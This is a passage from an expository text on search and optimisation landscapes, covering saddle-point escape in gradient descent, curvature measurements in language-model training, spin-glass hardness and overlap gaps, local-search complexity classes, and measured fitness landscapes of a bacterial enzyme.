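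Several saddle points in a row can slow gradient descent much more than one. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, constructed a smooth function of *d* variables on which gradient descent passes *d* saddle points in turn before it reaches a local minimum. As it leaves each saddle point, it moves closer to the line that leads straight into the next. Each escape therefore takes longer than the last by a constant factor, and the total time is exponential in *d*. This happens from ordinary random starting points, such as one drawn uniformly from a cube.

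At the rates in the example above, the delay builds up quickly. Suppose each saddle point has its own escape variable, which halves at every step before the search arrives there and grows by 50% at every step afterward. If the first escape takes five steps, the second takes about nine and the third about 23. Escaping ten saddle points takes about 39,000 steps in total, and escaping twenty takes about 840 million.

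### Small random perturbations

The delay depends on the search being extremely close to the wrong line, so a small random displacement can prevent it. In the same example, moving the escape variable to about one millionth on arrival at each saddle point would limit every escape to 35 steps, or 700 for all twenty. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, analysed an algorithm that does this:

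1. Take ordinary gradient descent steps while the slope is above a threshold.
2. When the slope falls below the threshold, move to a random point in a small ball around the current weights, unless the last such move was too recent.
3. Take a fixed number of further gradient steps.
4. If the loss has not fallen by a set amount, stop and return the weights from before the random move. Otherwise continue.

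Jin and colleagues proved that the starting points from which gradient descent gets stuck near a saddle form only a thin band, so a random move is very unlikely to land among them. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the algorithm finds a suitable stopping point within a number of steps of order

$$\frac{\ell\,(L(w_0) - L^*)}{\epsilon^2}\,\log^4\!\left(\frac{d\,\ell\,\Delta}{\epsilon^2\delta}\right)$$

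Here *d* is the number of weights, *ℓ* limits how fast the slope can change, *L*(*w*<sub>0</sub>) is the starting loss, *L*\* is the lowest possible loss, and Δ is an upper bound on *L*(*w*<sub>0</sub>) − *L*\*. The first factor is the standard bound on how long ordinary gradient descent takes to reach a slope below *ε*, so escaping saddle points adds only the logarithmic factor. Ignoring the other terms inside the logarithm, raising *d* from a million to a billion increases that factor about fivefold. An earlier bound, for noise at every step, grew at least as fast as *d*⁴, so the same change in *d* would increase it at least a trillionfold.

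The stopping point has a slope of at most *ε* and no curvature below −√(*ρε*), where *ρ* limits how fast the curvature can change. As *ε* shrinks to zero, this becomes a local minimum, provided that every saddle point has negative curvature in at least one direction, but it need not be a global minimum. In some problems, including several forms of matrix factorisation, mathematicians have proved that all local minima are global, so finding a local minimum is enough. On other landscapes, reaching the global minimum can take far longer. *Escaping Saddle Points Efficiently with Occupation-Time-Adapted Perturbations* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2020) cites results showing that a continuous form of simulated annealing may need time exponential in the number of dimensions to get close to it.

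The condition on saddle points also matters. A network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, and is trained to multiply by 1, has loss ½(1 − *w*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub>)². The origin is a saddle point where the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1. With three weights, the loss is ½(1 − *w*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>3</sub>)² and every eigenvalue at the origin is zero, although raising all three weights together still lowers the loss. If each weight starts at one millionth and the learning rate is 0.1, gradient descent takes about 145 steps to leave the saddle with two weights and about 10 million with three.

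Guo and colleagues use a record of past positions to choose the direction of the random move. If a weight has spent most of its time above its current value, the algorithm is more likely to push it lower. On the function *x*³, gradient descent from the right slows to a halt at zero. The record makes the algorithm more likely to move left, where the function keeps falling. Guo and colleagues proved that the method is at least as fast as the version without a record, and it was faster in their experiments on small networks.

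### Bad minima, extra width and connecting paths

The loss of a neural network can have bad local minima even in high dimension. In 2018, Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir studied small two-layer networks that learn to imitate a target network of the same size, so a perfect solution exists. They gave a computer-assisted proof that the loss can have bad local minima when the network has between 6 and 20 hidden units (the units between input and output), however many inputs it has. In their experiments, training often ended at such minima, but these minima became much rarer when the trained network had slightly more hidden units than the target.

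There are also doubts about the comparison with random surfaces. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, note that it assumes independent variables and a particular kind of redundancy among the weights, and that nobody has verified these assumptions for practical networks. Theorists have proved that deep linear networks, whose units only multiply their inputs by weights and add the results, have no bad local minima under the squared-error loss, but the proof does not cover cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. These networks can also have saddle points without any negative eigenvalue, as in the three-weight example.

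The stronger case for large networks rests on their having more weights than they need, which is called overparameterisation. Huang and Deng describe a proof by Quynh Nguyen about sufficiently overparameterised networks with piecewise-linear units, such as ReLUs. It shows that, for any level of loss, the weight settings with loss at or below that level form a connected set. Every starting point therefore has a path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises above its starting value. Such a network cannot have an isolated bad valley, because leaving one would require increasing the loss first.

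Experiments on trained networks have found routes similar to the detour that the third bit opened in the earlier example. If two training runs end at different weights, the straight line between them usually crosses a region of high loss, but the loss often stays low along some curved path between them. Researchers call this mode connectivity.

Many of these paths come from symmetries. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged, so a network has continuous families of equivalent solutions. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, together with their weights, also leaves the output unchanged, so a layer of 100 units has about 10<sup>158</sup> equivalent arrangements.

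However, moving among equivalent arrangements does not lower the loss by itself. Low-loss paths between trained networks connect places that training has already reached, so they are weak evidence about whether training could have become stuck on the way. Nguyen's theorem rules out gaps like the one on Jump, but it shows only that a route exists, and gradient descent may not follow it.

### Measurements from 2026

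Recent measurements suggest that large networks spend most or all of training at points with some downward curvature. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of language models with up to 787 million weights during pretraining, the main stage in which they learn to predict text. They found downward curvature throughout, but it was generally less than a tenth as strong as the largest upward curvature.

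The weights of these models were still changing, so the measurements do not show that the models were at saddle points. Negative curvature also does not mean that much better weights are nearby. If the curvature stayed the same further out, the weights would change faster and faster in the downhill direction, and the loss would fall without limit. Cai and colleagues found that training stays stable, so the curvature must change within a short distance.

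*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) examined a case where training did stall, and reports negative curvature at every setting tested during the plateau in the loss. At one representative point, the largest curvature was about 2.8 and the most negative about −0.005. Steps along a direction with positive curvature *λ* are stable only if 1 − *ηλ* stays between −1 and 1, which limits the learning rate *η* to about 0.71 here. At that rate, plain gradient descent would need roughly 650 steps to move ten times further along the direction of most negative curvature. The lowest curvature was positive, at about 0.0001, only after training had converged, so the converged point was the first true local minimum of the run.

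The largest model with a published measurement gives weaker evidence. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) found very large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights. But the measurement used short passages from a standard text collection, and the training data are not public. A model can be at a minimum for its own training data and still have downward directions on other text. The paper describes the result as only indicative.

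### Learning rates and gradient noise

A high learning rate can get a search out of a narrow minimum without any randomness. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 25, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by −1.5, so the search jumps from side to side and moves further away each time. At a learning rate of 0.05 the factor is −0.25, and the search settles. In general, a learning rate of *η* makes every minimum with curvature above 2/*η* unstable.

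Earlier experiments found that gradient descent on neural networks tends to drift towards this limit, called the edge of stability. The largest curvature rises to about 2/*η* and then stays near it. The loss rises on some steps but falls over longer periods. Cai and colleagues found a corresponding limit in most of their language-model training, where each step uses a random batch of examples. In one test, a local approximation of the loss remained stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times. The effect disappeared when the learning rate was low, as it is near the end of training, and when the batches were small enough. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) also found that a language model with 150 million weights trained at such an edge, and that the character of the edge depended on the batch size.

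Random batches also add noise, because the slope on one batch differs from the slope on the whole dataset. Physicists often compare this noise to temperature, as in simulated annealing, but Huang and Deng point out that its strength varies with direction and with the current weights. The noise tends to be strongest where the curvature is high, so it is effective at moving a search out of narrow minima. But the escape direction at a saddle point may be almost flat, and the noise along it may be weak. Jin and colleagues' algorithm avoids this problem by making random moves that are equally likely in every direction.

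The 2026 measurements are about whether training is stable, and don't show that noise moves large models from bad minima to good ones. Theory does guarantee that adding noise lets training escape saddle points with negative curvature, the kind of trap that most resembles what was measured.

### Equipment and scope

These searches slowed down mostly in nearly flat regions around saddle points, and they escaped along directions in which the loss curved weakly downwards. When every saddle point has such a direction, Jin and colleagues' algorithm can get past them all, and the number of steps it takes grows only polylogarithmically with the number of weights. Besides the gradient, it needs only a source of random numbers, a step counter and a few thresholds. Extra weights can also remove isolated bad valleys, but theory gives no size known to be enough for practical networks.

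All of these results concern the weights of a network with a fixed loss. Adding a layer, choosing different training data or rewriting the loss changes the landscape, and gradient descent has no slope to follow from a network with 12 layers to one with 13. Searching among such choices is discrete, closer to searching the bit strings of Jump, and evolutionary biologists have counted the peaks of discrete landscapes directly. Gradient descent also cannot correct a mistake in the objective. If a tenth of the training images have the wrong labels, a large enough network can reach the global minimum by learning every wrong label.

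## Spin glasses and random constraint problems

High dimension helps gradient descent because a point with a poor score usually has some direction that improves it. On some high-dimensional landscapes, the search reaches points with no such direction before it finds the best solution, and mathematicians have proved that broad families of algorithms fail to reach the best solution on these landscapes. The best-understood examples come from spin glasses, magnetic materials whose atoms pull on one another in conflicting ways.

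A simple model treats each atom as a spin with the value +1 or −1. Suppose an arrangement of three spins scores one point for each pair with opposite values. If the first two are opposite, the third must match one of them, so no arrangement scores more than 2 out of 3. With thousands of spins and random interactions, such conflicts can create exponentially many local optima.

### The threshold energy

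In a *p*-spin glass, the spins interact in groups of *p*. A configuration *σ* of *N* spins has the score

$$H(\sigma) = N^{-\frac{p-1}{2}} \sum_{i_1,\dots,i_p} g_{i_1 \dots i_p}\, \sigma_{i_1} \cdots \sigma_{i_p}$$

The numbers *g* come from a normal distribution and stay fixed during the search. Physicists usually reverse the sign, call the result energy and minimize it, but here higher is better. In the spherical version, the spins can take any real values whose squares add up to *N*, so a search can follow the slope.

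Sellke (2025), in *Tight Low Degree Hardness for Optimizing Pure Spherical Spin Glasses*, uses a close link between height and curvature. If a point has height *E* (its score divided by *N*), the curvatures there spread over a range whose upper end is about

$$2\sqrt{p(p-1)} - pE$$

A few curvatures may lie outside the range. For *p* = 3 and *E* = 1.5, the upper end is 0.4, so any point with zero slope at that height is a saddle point with many directions leading up. At *E* = 1.633 the upper end reaches zero. Above that height, points with zero slope are local optima, except perhaps along a handful of directions. The height at which this happens is the threshold energy:

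$$E_{\text{th}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{p-1}{p}}$$

Some states are higher than the threshold. For *p* = 3 the best height is about 1.657, and the threshold is only 1.4 per cent lower. For *p* = 10 the best height is about 2.14, and the threshold is 1.90, which is 11 per cent lower. These figures are limits for large *N*, so adding more spins does not close the gap.

Langevin dynamics follows the slope uphill with random noise added to its motion. In *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics*, Sellke (2023) proved that when the noise is weak, the search gets arbitrarily close to the threshold within a time that does not depend on *N*. Below the threshold, the noise moves the search past saddle points, as the random moves do in Jin and colleagues' algorithm. But in any running time that does not grow with *N*, the search almost never gets past the threshold. Sellke could not prove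 that gradient ascent without noise climbs as high in a comparable time.

Brice Huang and Sellke had earlier shown that no algorithm can beat the threshold if its output changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in its input, with a constant that does not depend on *N*. Sellke extended this to algorithms that are stable only on average, including those that calculate each spin as a polynomial of fixed degree in the numbers *g*. Specialists believe that beating the threshold takes exponential time for any algorithm. Proving this would require settling whether P equals NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

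### The overlap gap property

Many of these proofs rely on how far apart the good solutions are. *The Overlap Gap Property* (Gamarnik, 2021) says that a problem has an overlap gap if any two solutions scoring within *μ* of the best are either at most *ν*<sub>1</sub> apart or at least *ν*<sub>2</sub> apart, where *ν*<sub>1</sub> is smaller than *ν*<sub>2</sub>. The property matters only if some pairs are at least *ν*<sub>2</sub> apart.

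One of Gamarnik's examples is a club of *N* members in which a random half of all pairs know each other. The task is to find the largest clique, a group whose members all know one another. For large *N*, the largest clique has about 2 log<sub>2</sub> *N* members. A simple algorithm finds cliques of about half that size, and nobody has found a fast algorithm that does better since Richard Karp posed the challenge in 1976.

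Counting shows where the gap comes from. The expected number of pairs of cliques that each have *α* log<sub>2</sub> *N* members, and share *x* log<sub>2</sub> *N* of them, is roughly

$$2^{(\log_2 N)^2\left(\frac{x^2}{2} - x + 2\alpha - \alpha^2\right)}$$

For *α* = 1.8 the exponent is negative when *x* lies between 0.47 and 1.53, so a large club almost certainly has no such pairs, and any two cliques of this size share either most of their members or few of them. This gap in overlap appears only when *α* is above 1.71. For a closely related problem, arguments that compare more than two solutions at once lower this threshold to 1, which is where the known algorithms stop.

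An algorithm is stable if a small change to the problem changes its output only a little. Gamarnik explains why such an algorithm can't cross the gap:

1. Take two unrelated instances of the problem, and turn the first into the second by small changes, such as redrawing one acquaintance at a time.
2. Suppose that the gap also holds between solutions of different instances in this sequence, and that good solutions of the first instance are all at least *ν*<sub>2</sub> away from good solutions of the last.
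3. Run the algorithm on every instance, and measure how far each output is from the first output. This distance starts at zero and must end at *ν*<sub>2</sub> or more.
4. If every output is a good solution, the distance can never lie between *ν*<sub>1</sub> and *ν*<sub>2</sub>, so at some point a single small change must carry it across the whole gap.

For example, if the gap runs from 10 to 40, an algorithm whose output moves by at most 5 at each change would have to produce a distance inside the gap, so at least one of its outputs is not a good solution. The argument applies to any stable algorithm, not only to those that search by small moves within one landscape.

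### The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model

If *p* is 2 and every spin is +1 or −1, the spin glass is the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. When an adversary picks the interactions, even finding a good approximation to the best score is NP-hard, so a fast method for doing it would also give a fast way to solve every problem in NP. With random interactions, the landscape still has exponentially many local optima, but an efficient algorithm can find a score close to the best.

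*Optimization of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (Montanari, 2018) gives an algorithm that reaches at least a fraction 1 − *ε* of the best score, for any *ε* > 0. It takes *C*(*ε*)*N*² operations, where *C*(*ε*) depends only on *ε*, and its probability of success tends to 1 as *N* grows. The best score is about 0.763 per spin. Rounding the main eigenvector of the interaction matrix, a standard method, reaches only 0.637.

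Montanari's algorithm gives each spin a real number, adjusts all the numbers in small steps by multiplying them by the interaction matrix, and rounds them to +1 or −1 at the end. The valleys between configurations therefore don't obstruct it in the way they obstruct a search that flips one spin at a time.

The guarantee depends on an assumption about the overlap between two configurations, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they agree on exactly half of the spins. When both are drawn at random, with high scores strongly favoured, their possible overlaps for large *N* must fill the whole range from zero to some maximum. Physicists had long believed this assumption before Lopatto (2026), in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, proved it at every temperature low enough for the system to be a spin glass. Chen (2026), in *FRSB in the SK spin glass*, extended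 the result to zero temperature, where only the best configurations count. ChatGPT 5.6 wrote Chen's proof, which Chen reports having checked, though he allows that errors may remain.

Herman, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *A Fully Polynomial Approximation Algorithm for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Model*, reduced the work to order *N*²/*ε*, not counting the computation of some functions that are the same for every instance. They still assume that there is no gap. Using each matrix multiplication for several steps made this saving possible, and they credit that idea to a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

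An algorithm can get near the best score without finding a firm local optimum, one that small changes would clearly make worse. Huang and Sellke (2025), in *Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses*, proved that polynomial algorithms whose degree grows more slowly than *N* almost never find such an optimum in this model, even though exponentially many exist.

### A constraint problem that algebra solves

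An XORSAT problem is a list of equations about bits, in which ⊕ means addition with 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. Take four bits and four equations:

- *x*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *x*<sub>2</sub> ⊕ *x*<sub>3</sub> = 1
- *x*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *x*<sub>2</sub> ⊕ *x*<sub>4</sub> = 1
- *x*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *x*<sub>3</sub> ⊕ *x*<sub>4</sub> = 1
- *x*<sub>2</sub> ⊕ *x*<sub>3</sub> ⊕ *x*<sub>4</sub> = 0

The score is the number of equations that hold. The string 1111 satisfies the first three. Flipping its first bit makes all four equations fail, and flipping any other bit leaves only two holding, so 1111 is a local optimum. The only solution, 1000, is three flips away.

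| Bits that differ from the solution | Strings | Equations satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

Strings further from the solution score higher, except for the solution itself and the string with every bit wrong. A climber that always makes the best single flip finds the solution from only five of the 16 possible starting strings.

Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving simultaneous equations, does not use the score. Adding the first two equations gives *x*<sub>3</sub> ⊕ *x*<sub>4</sub> = 0, so *x*<sub>3</sub> and *x*<sub>4</sub> are equal. Adding the first and third shows that *x*<sub>2</sub> equals *x*<sub>4</sub>. The last equation then gives *x*<sub>2</sub> = *x*<sub>3</sub> = *x*<sub>4</sub> = 0, and the first gives *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1. For *n* equations in *n* unknowns, this takes at most about *n*³ operations.

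Gamarnik's argument does not apply to elimination because elimination is unstable. Changing a single bit of the problem, the right-hand side of the last equation, from 0 to 1 changes the solution from 1000 to 1111, which differs in three of its four bits.

Large random XORSAT problems have an overlap gap, and researchers long treated them as an exception because of their algebraic structure. Gaussian elimination is also a specialised tool. If no string satisfies every equation, it reveals the contradiction but doesn't find the string that satisfies the most equations.

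### Shortest paths and the choice of landscape

Li and Schramm (2024) found a second exception that was harder to dismiss. In *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*, they studied the shortest path between two points in a random network, a problem that first-year students learn to solve efficiently. They proved that two nearly shortest paths are either the same or share almost none of their links, because two different paths that shared many links would usually form a short loop, and such loops are rare.

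The overlap gap does imply here that any polynomial of fixed degree fails with at least some small, constant probability. But a polynomial whose degree grows as log *n*/log log *n*, where *n* is the number of points, succeeds with probability tending to 1. Li and Schramm conclude that the gap may rule out only near-perfect reliability, while most users would be content with an algorithm that often works. In the months after their paper first appeared, Huang and Sellke strengthened the method for many other problems, so that it rules out even moderate success rates.

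Koehler and Shin (2025), in *Overlap Analysis of the Shortest Path Problem*, traced the difficulty to the choice of candidates. They let each candidate be a tree that connects the starting point to every other point, and scored it by the total distance from the start to all the other points. This removes both the overlap gap and the local optima. A tree that is not the best can always be improved, because some point has a shorter route to the start through a different neighbour. Reattaching the point there shortens its route and the routes of all points beyond it.

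Finding the shortest routes to every point is a larger problem than finding the one route the user wants, but it is easier to search. Like the third bit in the four-move detour, the extra variables created a rising path, here by recording useful partial results.

The perceptron, a single artificial neuron, shows another limit on what can be predicted from geometry. The task is to choose weights of +1 or −1 that satisfy a list of random constraints. In one version, almost all solutions are isolated from one another however few constraints there are per weight, yet Gamarnik thinks fast algorithms can probably solve the problem when there are few enough. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) proves the claim in its title without using an overlap gap. Any stable algorithm that reliably succeeds must therefore be finding the rare solutions that have others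 nearby.

*Parametric RDT approach to computational gap of symmetric binary perceptron* (2026) describes the general role of overlap gaps in hardness as still undetermined. Overlap gaps do rule out many specific classes of algorithm. According to *The Quantum Overlap Gap Property and Algorithmic Hardness* (2026), an unstable algorithm may still succeed, but it would often have to use the problem's structure in a fundamentally new way. Gaussian elimination uses the structure of XORSAT in this way.

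### When even a local optimum is hard to find

In the worst case, even reaching a local optimum can be hard. Computer scientists study this difficulty with the complexity class PLS (polynomial local search). *The Complexity of Finding Local Optima in Contrastive Learning* (2025) defines PLS as the class of problems with fast procedures for producing a first solution, scoring any solution, and either improving a solution or confirming that it is a local optimum. Each step is fast, but reaching a local optimum may take exponentially many steps.

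One example is dividing the points of a network into two groups, moving one point at a time, to maximize the total weight of the links between the groups. If every link weighs 1, each improvement adds at least 1 to the total, so a network with 1,000 links allows at most 1,000 improvements. If the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 10<sup>301</sup> improvements. Alejandro Schäffer and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1991 that the weighted version is PLS-hard, so a fast method for finding a local optimum would give a fast method for every problem in PLS. Most specialists doubt that such a method exists.

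The problem in this class that corresponds to the one-bit climber is called Flip. Given a circuit that scores strings of bits, the task is to find a string that no single flip improves. Flip is among the hardest problems in PLS, and *PLS-complete problems with lexicographic cost functions* (2025) shows that this remains true when the circuit has only one layer of gates.

Finding a second local optimum can be harder than finding the first. Kobayashi, Kurita and Yamaguchi (2025) proved in *Finding One Local Optimum Is Easy* that finding two local optima is NP-hard for several unweighted problems, including the network split with equal weights. Restarting a search therefore carries no general guarantee of reaching a different local optimum quickly.

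For gradient descent, the corresponding class is CLS (continuous local search). In *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020) studied how hard it is to find a point where gradient descent stops in a bounded region, which can include a point on the boundary where the slope leads outside. They proved that this problem is complete for CLS, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class, even when the region is a square. They also proved that CLS consists of exactly the problems in both PLS and PPAD, a class that includes finding equilibria in games.

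The hard cases require extreme precision. Under the standard bound, gradient descent needs at most on the order of 1/*ε*² steps to reach a slope below *ε*. That is about a million steps for *ε* = 0.001, but about 10<sup>30</sup> for *ε* = 2<sup>−50</sup>, a number a computer can write down in a few dozen bits. At ordinary precision, gradient descent is fast even in high dimension, so the result is no obstacle to training neural networks.

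Two papers from 2026 examine what else the hardness depends on:

- *The Complexity of KKT Points of Quadratic Programs with Polynomially-Bounded Coefficients* (2026) proves that finding an exact stopping point stays CLS-complete for quadratic functions of many variables between 0 and 1, even when the coefficients are small whole numbers. Earlier proofs had used enormous coefficients.
- *Finding Stationary Points under Higher-Order Smoothness* (2026) compares a square with the unbounded plane, where finding a point of nearly zero slope is PLS-complete and so probably harder. For a standard class of functions of two variables, the best deterministic method needs on the order of 1,000 evaluations in the square at *ε* = 10<sup>−6</sup>, and about a million on the plane.

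### Do design problems have these barriers?

If the usual beliefs about these complexity classes are correct, the worst-case results show that some instances are hard, but not that typical ones are. The spin-glass results concern typical instances, but only of problems whose instances are drawn from a known probability distribution. Someone improving a computer program has a single problem whose structure comes from people, and there is no agreed distribution from which to calculate an overlap gap.

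Li and Schramm list some features that may explain why shortest paths are easy to find despite the gap. There are relatively few near-optimal paths, the gap is absent in a small but noticeable share of networks, and a path must be unbroken to count. Programs have a similar all-or-nothing requirement, since one misplaced symbol can stop them from running. But nobody knows which of these features matters, so we can't infer from this similarity whether good programs are easy to find.

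Even if a design problem resembled a spin glass, the loss from missing the optimum might be small. A search that stops 1.4 per cent below the best possible score may be good enough, though finding a clique only half the size of the largest may not be.

Nobody knows an efficient way past the threshold of the spherical *p*-spin glass, and extra dimensions do not provide one. A short program can escape the XORSAT trap in at most about *n*³ operations, so the minimum requirement that matters there is the competence to recognise that the constraints are linear equations. A system that improves itself only by flipping bits and comparing scores would have to find Gaussian elimination by searching among algorithms, and that search has its own landscape.

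## Evolution in proteins and bacteria

There is no agreed way to estimate how rugged a design problem is, but biologists have begun to measure natural landscapes directly. In evolution, the candidates are genotypes (versions of an organism's DNA), the moves are mutations, and the objective is fitness, which for bacteria is roughly how fast they multiply.

### The measured landscape of one enzyme

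One of the largest measured landscapes covers part of the gene for DHFR, an enzyme that the bacterium *Escherichia coli* needs to live. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) edited nine neighbouring letters of the gene, which encode three of the enzyme's amino acids. Each letter has four possible values, giving 4<sup>9</sup> = 262,144 variants, and they obtained data on 99.7 per cent of them. They grew all the variants together in a low dose of trimethoprim, an antibiotic that blocks DHFR, and sequenced the DNA before and after to identify the fitter variants, which had become more common.

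Only about 7 per cent of the variants produced a working enzyme. Papkou and colleagues analysed the largest connected network of working variants and their immediate neighbours, and found 514 peaks. Of these, 408 were less fit than the natural gene, and 74 were high peaks with at least a hundred times the natural gene's resistance to the antibiotic.

They then simulated a million adaptive walks. Each walk started at a random variant and moved by single mutations, chosen according to their probability of spreading through a large population. Only 14 per cent of the peaks were high, but 76.5 per cent of the walks ended on one of them, after 5.6 mutations on average. In a more detailed simulation with competing individuals, 73.1 per cent of populations reached a high peak within 100,000 generations.

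High peaks were easy to reach because they had large basins of attraction. A peak's basin is the set of variants from which some path leads up to it without losing fitness. A typical high peak had a basin of 93,597 variants, or 69 per cent of the landscape, while a typical low peak had a basin of only 28 variants. Most of the fitness depended on having one of two chemically similar amino acids at the middle position, and these two also have similar genetic codes. Once a walk reached a variant with either one, it could go on to reach many high peaks.

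The walks that failed seem to have done so more often because of where they started than because of chance. When Papkou and colleagues ran 1,000 walks from each of 1,000 variants, 209 of the variants never led to a high peak. Repeating the search from one of those variants would be useless, but starting from a different variant would probably work.

Real populations of *E. coli* can end up on a lower peak in the same gene. In *Adaptation to mutational inactivation of an essential gene*, Rodrigues and Shakhnovich (2019) disabled DHFR by changing that middle amino acid, then let the bacteria adapt. In three populations, the amino acid changed to cysteine, which only partly restored the enzyme. On the landscape that Papkou and colleagues measured, peaks with cysteine at that position have intermediate fitness, and their basins share on average only 1.6 per cent of variants with those of the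 high peaks.

Other landscapes give some support to the main result. *How far can you go?* describes a separate study of DHFR in which most starting sequences could also reach the highest peak. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* examines short DNA sites that control genes. High peaks made up only 0.4 to 2.8 per cent of all peaks in these landscapes, but they were more accessible than low ones. However, all of these landscapes cover very short stretches of DNA. The DHFR experiment also could not reliably detect fitness differences below 5 per cent, so some of its recorded peaks may be measurement errors.

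### Kauffman's NK model

Papkou and colleagues estimate that a completely random landscape would have about as many peaks as the DHFR landscape. The usual model of such landscapes is the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed in the 1980s. A genotype *x* has *N* sites, each 0 or 1, and its fitness is the average of one contribution per site:

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x_i;\ \text{the states of } K \text{ other sites})$$

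Each contribution is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each combination of the *K* + 1 states it depends on. If *K* is 0, the best state at each site doesn't depend on the other sites, so the landscape has a single peak. If *K* is *N* − 1, each mutation changes all the contributions, so a genotype's fitness gives no information about the fitness of its neighbours.

In that fully random limit, a genotype and its *N* neighbours have *N* + 1 independent fitness values, each equally likely to be the highest. The genotype is therefore a peak with probability 1/(*N* + 1), and the expected number of peaks is 2<sup>*N*</sup>/(*N* + 1).

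| Sites | Genotypes | Expected peaks | Share that are peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 93 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 50,000 | 4.8% |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 35 million | 3.2% |

Each added site almost doubles the number of peaks but reduces their share of all genotypes. Weaker interactions produce far fewer peaks. In *Novelty Search Promotes Antigenic Diversity in Microbial Pathogens*, a simulated landscape with ten sites and *K* = 2 had only eight.

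Similarly, on the smooth random surfaces discussed earlier, minima become a smaller share of critical points as dimensions increase, but their number still grows exponentially. In both cases, the chance that a point is an optimum also depends on its height. In the random NK model, a genotype that is fitter than a fraction *q* of all others is a peak only if all *N* of its neighbours are less fit, which has probability *q*<sup>*N*</sup>. With 20 sites, this is about one in a million for a genotype of middling rank and 36 per cent for one at the edge of the top 5 per cent. Extra dimensions therefore help a search to leave poor genotypes.

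But a peak that outranks most genotypes can still have low fitness. With 20 sites, a typical peak outranks about 95 per cent of genotypes and has a fitness of about 0.62, compared with an average of 0.5 and a best of about 0.80. With 100 sites, a typical peak has a fitness of about 0.57, while the best is near 0.81. With *N* sites, each step of the search is limited to *N* neighbours, but the best genotype is one in 2<sup>*N*</sup>. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* applies the theory of smooth random surfaces to evolution and similarly concludes that a population will probably finish at a local maximum, even though there are many more saddle points.

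The DHFR landscape is easier to climb than its number of peaks suggests because working variants cluster together. Papkou and colleagues' counts imply that a working variant has about 18 working neighbours out of a possible 27, compared with about two if working variants were scattered at random.

### Neutral networks and detours

A population may also be able to leave a peak without losing fitness, by moving along a neutral network, which is a set of genotypes with the same fitness connected by single mutations. The evolutionary biologist Sergey Gavrilets argued in the 1990s that such networks should be common when genotypes have many sites. If fit genotypes are scattered at random, they start to form a large connected network once each has, on average, more than about one fit neighbour. This requires more than about one genotype in 20 to be fit when there are 20 sites, but only about one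 in 1,000 when there are 1,000 sites.

Moving along a neutral network changes which mutations are available next. For example, the DNA triplets TTA and CTA both encode the amino acid leucine. No single mutation turns TTA into a triplet for proline, but one mutation turns CTA into CCA, which encodes proline. A population at TTA can therefore reach proline by first mutating to CTA, which leaves the protein unchanged. Andreas Wagner, one of the biologists behind the DHFR measurements, has studied this effect extensively.

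Neutral moves didn't help on Jump, where every local optimum is equally far from anything better. They help only if some parts of the network border a better solution. Exactly neutral mutations may also be rare. Even a switch between two codes for the same amino acid can measurably affect fitness in a large population, so Papkou and colleagues treated no mutation as neutral in their main analysis.

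Extra dimensions can also provide a path that rises all the way, like the four-move detour in the three-bit example. Biologists call this an extradimensional bypass. It lets a population acquire two mutations that are harmful separately but helpful together, as in the two-bit trap, without first becoming less fit. Suppose each of a gene's other sites has an independent 1 per cent chance of opening such a detour. With ten other sites, the chance of at least one detour is about 10 per cent, and with 300 it is 95 per cent.

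About one in eight pairs of mutations in the DHFR landscape interacted in this way, yet bypasses mattered little there. The shortest rising path to a high peak averaged 6.65 mutations, hardly more than the average of 6.06 that separated the starting variant from the peak. This is largely because mutations can occur in many orders. Five mutations can occur in 120 orders, and 21 per cent of the direct paths of that length rose at every step, leaving about 25 usable paths. On the landscapes of the three *E. coli* regulators, by contrast, the rising paths to high peaks were often indirect.

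### Stochastic tunnelling

A large population can cross a fitness valley even when no rising or neutral path exists. At any time it contains a few individuals with harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed. If one of them acquires a second mutation that makes the pair beneficial, its descendants can take over, even though the intermediate type never became common. Biologists call this stochastic tunnelling.

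In a hypothetical population of a million on a fitness peak, each individual has a one-in-a-million chance per generation of acquiring each of the two mutations needed to reach a higher peak. The first mutation alone lowers fitness by 1 per cent, but the two together raise it 10 per cent above that of the original type.

1. One new intermediate appears per generation on average. Its line lasts long enough to contribute about 100 individuals in total, counted over the generations, so the population usually contains about 100 intermediates.
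2. Each has a one-in-a-million chance per generation of acquiring the second mutation. A double mutant therefore appears about once every 10,000 generations.
3. Most new mutants die out by chance while they are still few, even if they are fitter. With a 10 per cent advantage, about 18 per cent survive, so the crossing takes about 57,000 generations on average.

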